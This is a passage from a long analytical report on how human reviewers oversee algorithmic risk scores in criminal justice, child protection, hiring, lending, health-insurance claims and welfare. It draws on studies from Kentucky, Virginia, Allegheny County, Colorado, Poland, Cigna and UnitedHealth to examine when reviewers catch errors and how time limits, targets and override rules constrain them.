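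Racial gaps in Kentucky grew after the state adopted risk assessment, but Stevenson and Doleac attribute most of the increase to regional differences in how far judges followed the recommendations. If judges in mostly white counties follow lenient recommendations and judges elsewhere do not, the statewide gap will grow even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike.

In Virginia, Black offenders had higher scores on average, but Stevenson and Doleac found no statewide change in the racial gap in sentencing after the state introduced the score, though they could not rule out an increase of up to 12 per cent in the length of Black offenders' sentences relative to white offenders'. Among the half of judges who responded most to the score, Black offenders' sentences became about 17 per cent longer relative to white offenders'. This was partly because Black offenders had higher scores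 and partly because judges made more exceptions for white offenders. Among people without a low score, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to divert a Black offender than a white one with the same score and recommended sentence.

Other evidence is more favourable to judges. About a third of judges in the mid-Atlantic city treated white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk more equally than the algorithm did, and the more accurate judges tended to do better on this measure. But after someone on release committed a violent crime, judges in the city cut release rates by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and hardly at all for white ones. In Dane County, Imai and colleagues (2023) found that showing the judge the assessment had little effect on racial differences. Whether discretion narrows the racial gap therefore seems to depend on the judge, and a court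 would have to check its own overrides by race.

### Aims that the score leaves out

All the tests of accuracy count a decision as right only if it fits the outcome that the score predicts. A sentencing judge has other legitimate aims, including punishing in proportion to blame and rehabilitating the offender. If she shows mercy to someone who then reoffends, she may have judged the risk correctly and decided that something else mattered more.

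Virginia's judges appear to have departed from risk scores in favor of young people. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so it adds a lot to the score. Yet judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert offenders under 23 than older offenders with the same score and recommended sentence. They were also more lenient with women and the unemployed. Stevenson and Doleac doubt that judges simply failed to see that young offenders are risky. American law has long treated young people as less to blame because they are more impulsive and easily influenced, and many will grow out of crime.

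After judges began using risk scores, young offenders' chance of jail or prison rose by 4 percentage points relative to that of older offenders. Stevenson and Doleac estimated by simulation that it would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. The 2024 version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* concludes that strict compliance would have reduced incarceration overall but led to harsher sentences for the young. Deciding whether that trade-off is worthwhile requires a value judgment as well as accurate prediction.

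The same argument casts doubt on some of the large benefits researchers have expected from algorithms. A simulation of bail decisions by Kleinberg and colleagues suggested that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24 per cent without jailing more people. If judges knowingly release some risky teenagers, part of that gain would come from overruling the judges' values instead of correcting their predictions.

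*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) gives arguments for and against letting officials use discretion. Public policies often have vague or conflicting goals, and officials need room to balance them in each person's circumstances. But discretion also makes people depend on the judgement and morality of whichever official they meet. Green sees no objective way to decide how much discretion officials should have.

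This defence is weaker for the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city, because the law there allows them to consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues also tested whether other aims could explain their results. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 per cent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. When they grouped defendants by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge, at least 74 per cent of judges did worse in every group, so leniency towards the young cannot account for the results. They did not run the same test for family circumstances or employment, and a judge may have released a risky defendant because he was caring for a child. Many people would think that humane, but the law does not allow the judge to consider it.

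The defence also does not cover every departure in Virginia. A judge who diverts a young offender without the tick is generally outside the guidelines and must give a written reason, which someone could later check. But 56 per cent of the people who had the tick were not diverted, and judges did not have to explain those decisions. Nobody can tell from the sentencing sheet whether the judge had a good reason to refuse or had not looked at the box.

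## What happens when caseworkers, recruiters and lenders depart from scores

Child abuse hotline workers hear what has just happened to a child, which a score based on old records leaves out. This gives them an unusually good chance of correcting the algorithm, and the most encouraging evidence about human reviewers comes from child protection. Recruiters and lenders who work from application forms often have only the facts that the algorithm already has, and a large experiment on them had much worse results.

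### Wrong scores on a child abuse hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced its Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When somebody reports suspected abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending an investigator. The tool searches public records about the people involved and estimates how likely each child is to be placed outside the home or reported again. The screener sees one number from 1 to 20, the highest for any child in the report. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

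The county later discovered that the system had read details from some families' records as zero, so screeners had seen wrong scores for those families. Most of these scores were close to the correct ones, but some were far off. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares the screeners' decisions with both the displayed and the correct scores.

The screeners did pay attention to the tool. The county investigated about 45 per cent of reports both before and after August 2016, but it chose them differently afterwards. Among reports whose correct score would have earned the mandatory label, the share that screeners sent for investigation rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

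However, they did not follow the tool blindly. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher for investigation, compared with about 30 per cent of the rest. Reports that should have had the mandatory label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score was displayed, even if it was more than 12 points too low.

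Screeners were worse at correcting scores that were too high, and their corrections were clear only in the top range. They still screened in 57 per cent of the reports that the tool had given the mandatory label by mistake, compared with 66 per cent of all reports with the label.

Investigators' later decisions suggest that the screeners chose well. Among investigated reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the agency later provided services in more than half of those whose scores were too low, but in only 15 per cent of the others. This is weaker evidence than an outside measure of harm, because it depends on the agency's own judgement and covers only the reports that were investigated (the selective labels problem).

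The screeners do not seem to have detected the fault. Someone who read the family's records, listened to the caller and gave the score modest weight would produce the same pattern without realising that a number was wrong. The paper suggests that screeners might have noticed the fault if the tool had displayed the facts behind each score, but that they might instead have trusted this summary and stopped looking at the original records.

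Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues studied racial gaps in the same county in 2022. According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), they found that the tool's decisions would have been racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding it. This compares the workers with the tool acting alone, so it does not show that the county treated families more equally than before it had the tool. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compared screening before and after the tool was introduced and found little difference. The screen-in rate fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. Screeners could also narrow the gap by failing to investigate children who need help, so a narrower gap does not prove that decisions improved.

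### A randomised trial in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial in a large Colorado county to measure what happened to the children. It covered 4,681 children reported between November 2020 and March 2022. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers reviewed the new reports and chose roughly 30 per cent for investigation. For randomly chosen households, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 predicting how likely the county was to place a child in foster care within two years. The score summarised the family's history but did not include the new allegation, which the team heard in full before looking at the score.

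Children whose teams could see the score later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. If the score had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 7 times in 100 (p = 0.068), slightly more often than the 5 in 100 that researchers usually accept. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with abuse or neglect improved by 0.05 standard deviations, which narrowly met that standard (p = 0.046). The trial found no clear change in how many children were reported again or in how many went into foster care, but it was too small to detect even a fairly large change in foster care.

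The teams achieved this without following the score. They did not investigate more families, and they were about as likely to investigate children with low scores as those with high ones, whether or not they could see the scores. But they chose different children to investigate. The children they did not investigate had fewer hospital visits that suggested harm, and investigators found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited, up from 6 per cent. A county that judged the tool by how often staff agreed with high scores would have concluded that it had no effect.

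Notes from the meetings partly explain this. Teams were somewhat more likely to mention siblings, custody and changes over time when the score was available. Almost all the benefits came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes showed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams from having to piece together a long history, so they could focus more on what the caller had said. They cannot rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded teams to think about the family's past.

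The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the county had simply investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. Nobody can observe this, so they made assumptions that favoured the algorithm. The teams with the score still did slightly better, but the difference was within the margin of error. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that people decide well with a score than that they outperform the score alone.

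The trial's findings on race are less certain. Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median scores than other children with similar scores. This gap almost disappeared when teams had the score. But only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. Earlier versions of the paper also reported a highly statistically significant narrowing of gaps in children's health. A software error had produced that result, and Grimon and Mills now say the narrowing is not distinguishable from zero. The trial also belongs to a research programme led partly by one of the tool's developers, although the hospital records came from outside the child protection agency.

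A second trial had similar benefits, but staff responded to the score more directly. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo studied 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. When supervisors could see a score, children at the highest predicted risk received more services and more foster placements. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and there was no sign that racial gaps widened. Reports may have fallen partly because people are less likely to report a family once the child has left the home.

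### How caseworkers discuss a score

It is hard to tell from decisions and outcomes how reviewers reason. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where caseworkers discussed 207 reports. For a random selection of these reports, the caseworkers had a score from a tool much like the one in the Colorado trial. They were told to discuss the report first, then look at the score and take it into account in the final decision.

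When a very high or very low score matched the team's view, the caseworkers noted this and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues never saw them question a score that confirmed their view. The caseworkers tended to dismiss scores in the middle of the range, and one called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed the chance of foster care for each score, which was below 5 per cent for scores under 9 and 35 per cent for a score of 20. The teams could have chosen a percentage above which to investigate, but they discussed only the score.

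When a score contradicted their view, caseworkers looked for reasons the tool was wrong. They said it relied too much on family history, gave too much weight to particular facts such as a parent's drinking, or lacked context. Some explanations were sound. One team closed a report with a score of 19 because the old concerns that seemed to explain the score had already led to an investigation. Others were mistaken, for example when caseworkers assumed that a parent's criminal record had raised the score, although this tool did not use them.

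Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. In one, a score of 16 led the team to look again at a child's cuts, which might have come from abuse. In the other, which involved an allegation of sexual abuse, a score of 20 led the team to alert colleagues who were already dealing with the family. Across the reports, scores and decisions had no statistically significant relationship.

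These caseworkers clearly made the decisions themselves, but the study did not follow the children, so it cannot show whether the caseworkers were right to reject the scores. Because they questioned only scores they disagreed with, nobody would look for a mistake that a team and the tool both made.

The scores may have had so little effect in Douglas County partly because caseworkers there reached a view before seeing them. Teams in the Colorado trial saw the score after hearing the allegation but before deliberating. Deciding first protects a reviewer from anchoring on the score, but it may also give her a position to defend. Neither study compared the two arrangements. The Douglas County caseworkers were also new to their tool and knew that researchers were recording them.

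### Hiring and lending in Italy and Germany

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house scientific service, tested whether human reviewers prevent discrimination. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. In one task, applicants added sets of four numbers for five minutes, to represent job performance. In the other, each received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay.

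The researchers used the results to train two algorithms for each task. The "generic" version used gender and nationality, while the "fair" version left them out. Both generic versions strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from the two countries chose between these applicants. Those in human resources decided whom to hire, and those in banking decided whom to lend to. Each picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs, knowing the applicants' gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. The professionals earned more if an applicant they had chosen did well.

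The researchers divided the professionals into three groups: 460 decided without an algorithm, 474 had the fair one and 477 had the generic one. The algorithms graded each applicant overall and each characteristic separately, so a professional with the generic version could see minus signs next to the word "female". The researchers told those with the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told those with the fair version that relying on it would prevent this.

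The professionals chose the applicant with the much better overall grade only about 55 per cent of the time, where chance would have given 50. They followed the generic algorithm as often as the fair one, and rated the two algorithms about equally fair and accurate despite what the researchers had told them.

| Average result | No algorithm | Fair algorithm | Generic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
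| Repayment on a loan of 100, as chosen | 109 | 107 | 110 |
| Repayment if they had followed the algorithm | – | 115 | 120 |
| Sums completed by the person hired, as chosen | 59 | 60 | 60 |
| Sums if they had followed the algorithm | – | 61 | 65 |

Without an algorithm, the professionals did no better than if they had chosen at random, and having one did not help them. The table may overstate how well the algorithms performed, because the researchers had no separate group of applicants to test them on. In the table, the generic algorithm picked better performers than the fair one, so a participant who wanted to earn more had a reason to follow the one that discriminated.

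### How reviewers passed on one bias and added another

Professionals who decided without an algorithm favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair algorithm, the gender bias disappeared. The generic algorithm reversed it, so that professionals discriminated against women, even though they took the algorithm's strongest advice only slightly more often than chance. They also discriminated against Italians when they used the generic algorithm.

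Before making any choices, the professionals had said which kinds of applicant they favoured. Only 17 per cent had called gender irrelevant, and Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. These preferences affected their choices by about the same amount in all three groups.

In an example with invented numbers, a lender's own preference makes him 6 percentage points more likely to choose a German than an equally promising Italian, and the generic algorithm's grades add another 4 points. He will favour Germans by 10 points with the generic algorithm and by 6 with the fair one. Switching to the fair algorithm therefore removes only the 4 points that the generic one added, and having him review the generic algorithm's recommendations removes none of the bias.

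The experimenters' conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, concludes that people overrode the fair algorithm partly to suit their own discriminatory preferences. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the professionals may have chosen as they would have anyway and given the grades a little weight, since these preferences mattered just as much without an algorithm.

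The researchers do not see this as automation bias. The EU Policy Lab (2024), the part of the Joint Research Centre that ran the project, reported that people largely ignored the advice. The professionals rejected about 45 per cent of the algorithms' strongest recommendations, but they did not single out the discriminatory ones, and their overrides did not lead to better hires or loans.

Interviews with 13 of the participants help to explain why. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer advice on when to override an algorithm, and complained that they never learned whether a decision had been right. They also thought they were better than software at judging individual circumstances and "soft" qualities. They could not use this skill in the experiment, because they never met an applicant and the generic algorithm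 had already used every fact on the screen.

A recruiter who interviews people for a real job learns much more about them than six characteristics. The experiment is therefore more relevant to the first sorting of applications, when staff often work quickly from a form, than to the final choice between people they have met.

### When reviewers catch errors

Unlike the recruiters and lenders, the successful child-protection teams had information that the algorithm lacked. In the Colorado trial, the county deliberately kept the current allegation out of the score, partly to remind social workers that their own judgement mattered. Reviewers almost certainly need independent information to correct some errors, since a reviewer who sees only the algorithm's inputs cannot discover that a claimant's circumstances have changed.

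How much the extra information helps is harder to determine, because none of these studies gave it to some reviewers and withheld it from others. The evidence comes from comparing different people in different jobs. Extra information is also not enough by itself, since most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city had information their algorithm lacked and still made worse decisions than following the algorithm would have produced.

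A reviewer must also be able to see the error. Allegheny County's screeners could open the same records that the tool had misread. They were better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high, perhaps because a low score looks wrong beside a long history of reports. But they may also have been more afraid of leaving a child in danger than of investigating a family unnecessarily.

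The hiring and lending experiment shows that making a problem visible is not enough either. The professionals were shown the discrimination on screen, with a warning, and still passed it on. Reviewers also have to regard what they see as an error and have a reason to correct it. These professionals could earn a performance bonus, and most considered gender at least somewhat relevant.

Working in groups may help, but the evidence is slight. In the Colorado trial, the score did more to reduce some inequalities when larger teams used it. But the county did not assign team sizes at random, so the larger teams may have differed in other ways.

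The evidence on experience is mixed. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* suggests that Allegheny County's screeners did well partly because they had learned to interpret the records before the tool existed, but it could not test this by comparing them with people who joined later. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a 2022 study of hotline screening, found that senior workers were far more likely than junior ones to send a report for investigation, even when the score and other features of the case were the same. Experience evidently changes decisions, but this does not show that it improves them. In the hiring and lending experiment, 44 per cent of the professionals had worked in their field for more than five years and over half often used software to support decisions, yet as a group they chose no better than chance.

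Practice with an algorithm may not teach people when to distrust it. In an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, researchers describe an experiment in which people did not learn over several rounds to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Caseworkers in Douglas County had three hours of training, but some still did not know which records the score used.

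If the useful kind of experience is practice at reading case records without a score, agencies will struggle to preserve it. Child protection has high staff turnover, so within a few years most of a county's screeners may never have done the job without the tool. The county would then have to teach them to assess a family from the original records, perhaps by withholding the score in some of their cases.

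## How working conditions limit a reviewer's control

A reviewer who could spot an error from the case file still needs time to read it and an employer who tolerates disagreement. An organisation can leave her formal authority intact but limit her control by giving her too little time per case, withholding the file, counting her output or making it harder to override the algorithm than to agree with it. Most research on weak oversight has looked at the psychology of deference. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) instead studied Polish job centres and found that policy, the organisation, professionalism and technology all shaped how staff oversaw an algorithm.

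### Forty minutes or five

The invented benefits office has 1,000 flagged claims to review. At 40 minutes each, this takes about 667 hours, or 18 weeks of one person's full-time work. At 5 minutes each, it takes about 83 hours, or just over two weeks. Nobody can do the same work eight times as fast, so the shorter review has to leave out most of the work. The timings below are invented, but the tasks are ordinary.

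| Task | Full review | Short review |
|---|---|---|
| Read the flag and the claim form | 4 min | 3 min |
| Compare the form with payslips and bank statements | 12 min | – |
| Look up earlier claims and letters | 6 min | – |
| Telephone the claimant or the employer | 10 min | – |
| Weigh the evidence and decide | 4 min | 1 min |
| Write down the reasons | 4 min | 1 min |
| Total | 40 min | 5 min |

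The short review leaves out every step that could give the reviewer information the algorithm lacked. In the earlier example, reviewers released 500 of the 800 honest claimants and the office made 430 mistakes. Suppose that 100 of those 500 wrong flags came from obvious errors on the form, such as a misplaced decimal point, and that reviewers needed a payslip or a telephone call to correct the other 400. Reviewers with five minutes per claim clear the 100 and refuse all the other flagged claims, although the rules still allow them to clear any claim. The office now makes 800 mistakes, because it refuses 700 honest people and fails to flag 100 frauds.

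Some real reviews are much shorter. Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal records that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum examined. At that speed, the benefits office would finish its 1,000 claims in 20 minutes. Cigna's software, PXDX, compares the diagnosis on a claim with a list of the tests and procedures the company accepts for that diagnosis and picks out the mismatches. It does not predict anything. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so Cigna's doctors signed the denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

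Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, doubted this explanation because the company had been paying these claims before the system existed. Cigna also said that a denial never stopped anyone getting care, since the review came after the treatment. It denied that PXDX let doctors refuse claims without examining them, but declined to give details. A spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* also disputed the account. Two members of Cigna health plans sued the company in California in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, they argue that it broke state rules requiring a thorough, fair and objective review.

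Cigna also timed its slower reviews. In early 2022 its dashboards allowed four minutes to decide whether to approve an expensive procedure in advance and four and a half for a hospital discharge decision, according to a later ProPublica article that the campaign group PNHP republished. Medical directors complained to a colleague that they could not review the cases properly in four minutes.

Poland's job centres had a similar problem, though they had no profit motive. From 2014 they used a points system to sort unemployed people into three "profiles", which determined what help each person could apply for. People in the third profile, about a third of the unemployed, were shut out of most programmes. The software took the answers to eight of its 24 questions from existing records, and a counsellor filled in the other 16 during an interview. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing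 social citizenship through information technology*, report government figures of 234 unemployed people per counsellor in 2014. Interviews that December averaged 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds a question. The following year, 69 per cent of interviews took four minutes or less, so counsellors probably did not ask some of the questions.

### The file and the training

Extra time helps little if the reviewer cannot see the evidence. Cigna's doctors did not see patient records when they signed PXDX denials, and two of them said the claims lacked even basic details such as the patient's sex. One denial was for a $350 blood test that had found a vitamin D deficiency, and the patient's record showed the result. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient had no documented deficiency before the test. An outside doctor overturned it seven months after the test, and Cigna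 paid.

A reviewer may have the file but be unable to rely on it. In *An inspection of asylum casework June to October 2023*, Britain's chief inspector of borders and immigration found that the main computer system slowed decisions, staff morale was extremely low and the quality of the Home Office's data was "inexcusably awful". Someone who checks a recommendation against a bad record may overturn a sound recommendation or confirm a wrong one.

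Reviewers learn from their training which errors to look for. In its handbook, the Polish ministry told counsellors that they could change a profile if they sensed that a person's attitude did not match his answers. It also advised them to hide the questionnaire and its list of possible answers, in case people gave false answers to get more help. Counsellors therefore learned to watch for dishonest claimants, which would not have helped them notice when the scoring was wrong for someone who had told the truth.

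### Counting cases

Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PXDX cases each had cleared. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, which is about 40 hours of work at 1.2 seconds per claim but would have taken about four years of full-time work at four minutes per claim. A doctor who opened the files would have fallen far behind colleagues on the next scorecard, so Cigna did not need to forbid its doctors to open them.

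The opinion piece *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes how such pressure may build up. In Spatola's account, officials who are short of time and have productivity targets set by managers find that accepting the output is usually safe and always quicker, so they gradually stop examining it. Spatola, a social psychologist, also cites his own research, in which people who had come to rely on a system's direct answers became worse at noticing even obvious errors. The pathologists described earlier relied on their AI system only slightly more when they had ten seconds per image, so a time limit may do less harm at first than after people have worked under it for months.

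UnitedHealth, another large American insurer, used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need nursing care after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the estates of two patients sued the company in Minnesota. They allege that it stopped paying for care on the basis of these estimates, and that it disciplined staff who missed a target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length, or about five hours for a predicted stay of 20 days. UnitedHealth replied that the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that it bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract go ahead, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

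The Home Office says it puts no such pressure on staff who use IPIC, its tool for identifying and prioritising immigration cases. The tool applies rules to immigration records and recommends the next action to consider, and a member of staff accepts or rejects the recommendation. In a dispute over a freedom of information request, the department told the ICO, Britain's information regulator, that there are "no targets on levels of accept and rejects". It also said that IPIC is not trained on data, does no profiling and makes no automated decisions. The ICO's ruling, *Home Office* (2024), allowed the department to keep parts of the rules secret to protect immigration controls.

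The lack of a target for acceptances is a safeguard, since such a target would give staff a direct reason to agree. But a target for the number of recommendations staff review would have much the same effect if accepting one takes less time than rejecting it. To judge how much control staff have, an outsider would need to know how long they spend on each recommendation, how many they reject and how often the ones they accept turn out to be wrong.

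### When only an override needs a reason

Polish counsellors could change any profile the software suggested, but they had to type a justification, and a message reminded them that the system recorded all changes. They did not have to justify accepting a profile. Just under half of the counsellors changed a profile at least once, but counsellors changed only 0.58 per cent of all profiles. Later research by the same team gives a less precise figure, below 4 per cent.

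AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that staff rarely overrode the profiles, even though 44 per cent of local job centres said in an official evaluation that profiling was useless in their daily work. The article attributes this mainly to lack of time, and also to fear of what supervisors would do if someone later questioned the decision. A counsellor who changed a profile had to give a reason in her own name that the ministry could inspect, a risk she avoided by following the system even when the profile was wrong.

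A rule like this can limit overrides even if nobody sets a limit. Suppose the invented office allows five minutes per claim and requires a written justification for clearing a flag, which takes another ten minutes. Each justification takes as much time as reviewing two claims. If the reviewers cleared 530 claims, as they did in the first example, the justifications alone would take 88 hours, more than the 83 the office allows for the whole job.

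Accepting the third profile also saved counsellors work. They met people in the second profile as often as once a week, but some people in the third only twice a year. One counsellor called this "a big plus", because it gave her more time for the people she could help. She had little reason to ask whether a particular person belonged in the third profile, even if she was right about how to spend her time.

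Counsellors had more influence than the override rate suggests, because they chose which answers to enter. The list of reasons why someone might have difficulty taking a job had 22 options, and homelessness was not one of them. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" if a homeless person's main problem was having no address, and a lack of job-seeking skills if it was hygiene. Another strategy was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. Changing an answer took seconds and needed no justification, and the unemployed person could not see what the counsellor had ticked. The ministry had made it hard to override the result openly but left it easy to change the answers, so its records captured only a small part of the staff's influence. That influence does not amount to actual control, because nobody checked whether counsellors used it well.

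If only overrides need a written reason, a reviewer can avoid extra work by agreeing with the algorithm, whether or not it is right. There are still good arguments for making reviewers justify overrides. Most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city made worse decisions by departing from the algorithm, and a written reason gives a supervisor something to check. The Polish ministry also wanted to stop job centres from applying different standards to similar people. Requiring a reason for agreeing as well would remove the incentive to agree just to save work, but reviewers would then have to write a reason in every case.

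The ministry argued before Poland's constitutional court, the Trybunał Konstytucyjny, that profiling made help for the unemployed and public spending more effective, that it took away no rights, and that anyone could ask the job centre for a new profile. In *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt K 53/16* (2018), the court accepted the lack of a separate appeal against a profile. But it struck down the provision behind profiling because parliament had left the choice of personal data to a ministerial regulation instead of settling it by statute, not because the counsellors' review was weak. The government abolished the system in 2019.

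### Oversight as a job

Staff who used to decide cases themselves increasingly check a computer's decisions, which is a different job. AUTO-WELF (2025), a research project on automation in European welfare services, notes that new systems often change caseworkers' tasks and responsibilities as well as their tools. An organisation that treats checking as a small addition to the old job may give staff no time or training for it.

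Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked specialists in psychology and computer science to check an AI system's marking and then say what they needed to do it. The participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with more selective approaches, such as finding where the AI was weak and checking there, or concentrating on borderline marks.

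The participants had four kinds of needs. They wanted to know exactly what their task and responsibilities were, to understand what the AI could do and how it reached its marks, to contribute something that mattered, and to be able to discuss cases with other reviewers and exchange information with the AI. A benefits office that gives its reviewers only a queue of flagged cases and a button meets none of these needs.

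Faas and colleagues draw on earlier work that sets four conditions for effective oversight: reviewers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when they should, control over their own attention, and the motivation to do the job properly. Formal authority provides at most the power to intervene. A tired reviewer with a queue of similar cases may lack the attention and motivation, even if she has the file and knows the algorithm's error rate.

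A longer study suggests that a lighter workload would solve only part of the problem. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months while they oversaw an AI learning assistant used by 159 students. Each tutor had to review at least five conversations a week and comment on the assistant's behaviour. The tutors found the workload mostly tolerable and had considerable freedom in how they worked. But they disliked the repetition, the lack of contact with students and other tutors, and above all not knowing whether their comments made any difference.

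The researchers then changed the screen. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review made the work more interesting, and tutors valued a feature for sharing cases with each other. But they still doubted whether their comments mattered. This was reasonable, because the lecturer had decided to assess the quality of the comments before letting them change the assistant and used them for only one update, which no screen design could have made up for.

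Eight student tutors commenting on a study aid are in a very different position from a caseworker who can stop someone's income. The caseworker's decision takes effect at once, so she can at least see that it changed something. But she rarely learns whether it was right, and she handles far more than five cases a week.

### Whether careful review would cancel the savings

Institutions often buy an algorithm to save staff time, so they may object that carefully reviewing every case would use up the time saved. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built PXDX, told ProPublica that manually reviewing each denial would be an "administrative hassle" and require hiring many more medical directors. He is certain that the system saved billions of dollars, and argues that everyone benefits when insurers do not pay for unnecessary care.

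Whether the objection holds depends on where the savings come from. The invented office would need about 6,667 hours to give all 10,000 claims a full review, but only 667 to give one to each of the 1,000 flagged claims. The algorithm therefore saves nine tenths of the work without shortening any review. Cutting each review to five minutes saves a further 583 hours and, on the figures used earlier, causes 370 more mistakes. The office would save about an hour and a half of staff time for each additional mistake, and each additional honest person it refuses may be left unable to pay the rent.

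Cigna's savings depended much more on skipping careful review. Former executives said that processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the PXDX list. It estimated that the change would lead it to deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying and save about $2.4 million, and it added the test. The savings came to roughly $135 per denied claim, so the cost of ordinary review would have cancelled them.

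The list may still have been medically sound. If nearly all the claims rejected under it were for useless tests, the company could reasonably defend a policy of automatic denial with an easy appeal. But low cost cannot justify a doctor's signature on a denial that no doctor has considered.

The objection is stronger when public agencies make it, because review takes time away from helping people. If a Polish counsellor had interviewed each of 234 people for 40 minutes, one round would have taken 156 hours, or about four weeks, compared with 20 hours at the actual pace. Four weeks is a lot for an office already short of staff, but it is not an absurd amount of time to spend deciding who can get help for months afterwards.

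An office without the resources for this can review only some cases thoroughly, as the specialists in the marking exercise preferred to do, but it then has to decide what happens to the rest. Before PXDX, Cigna paid many small claims unchecked because checking them cost more than they were worth. For every five flagged claims the benefits office had no time to review, it would pay one fraudster if it approved them all and wrong four honest people if it refused them all.

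## What is settled before a reviewer sees the case

An office that can thoroughly review only some of its claims usually decides which ones when it sets up the algorithm. It also chooses then what to predict, which facts to use and what reviewers will see on the screen. These choices settle the outcome for most people. In the invented benefits office, 9,000 of the 10,000 claims never reach a reviewer.

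### What the algorithm predicts

The office wants to predict fraud, but its records show only the frauds that staff found. Suppose tenants and homeowners each made 1,000 claims, and 30 in each group were fraudulent. Staff investigated a random 60 per cent of the tenants' claims and a random 20 per cent of the homeowners', and found every fraud among them. The records will show about 18 frauds by tenants and 6 by homeowners. An algorithm trained on these records will rate tenants as three times as risky as homeowners, and it will seem accurate if the office tests it on the same records. A reviewer cannot discover the mistake from a tenant's file, because the mistake comes from other people's claims that staff did not investigate.

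In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston and Kawakami (2022) treat whether an algorithm's use is justified as a problem of validity, the social scientists' term for whether a measure captures what it is meant to capture. They propose questions for a team to discuss and answer in writing, including whether the prediction task is legitimate at all.

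The fields on a form also limit what an algorithm can take into account. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, describes a system that assessed whether sick people needed a carer. The form had a field for foot problems, and an assessor recorded that one person had none because that person was an amputee. The system applied rules written by people and made no predictions, but a form limits a predictive algorithm in the same way.

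An institution's choice of data also determines which faults it can find later. Britain's DWP could not check its model for Universal Credit advances for bias by race or sex, because too few of the people it flagged had answered the optional equality questions. It could check for bias by age, and found that the model flagged older people more often than people aged 35 to 44, but that staff refused a smaller share of the older people it flagged. An employee deciding one request at a time could not have seen this pattern. DWP concluded that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" and said it would retrain it.

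### Where the threshold lies

The invented office expected to catch 260 frauds by lowering its threshold to flag 2,000 claims instead of 1,000, but it caught 250. Sorting the claims by score shows what the extra flags achieved.

| Claims, from highest score to lowest | Fraudulent | Honest | Share fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 200 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Next 800 | 100 | 700 | 12.5% |
| Next 1,000 | 50 | 950 | 5% |
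| Last 8,000 | 50 | 7,950 | 0.6% |

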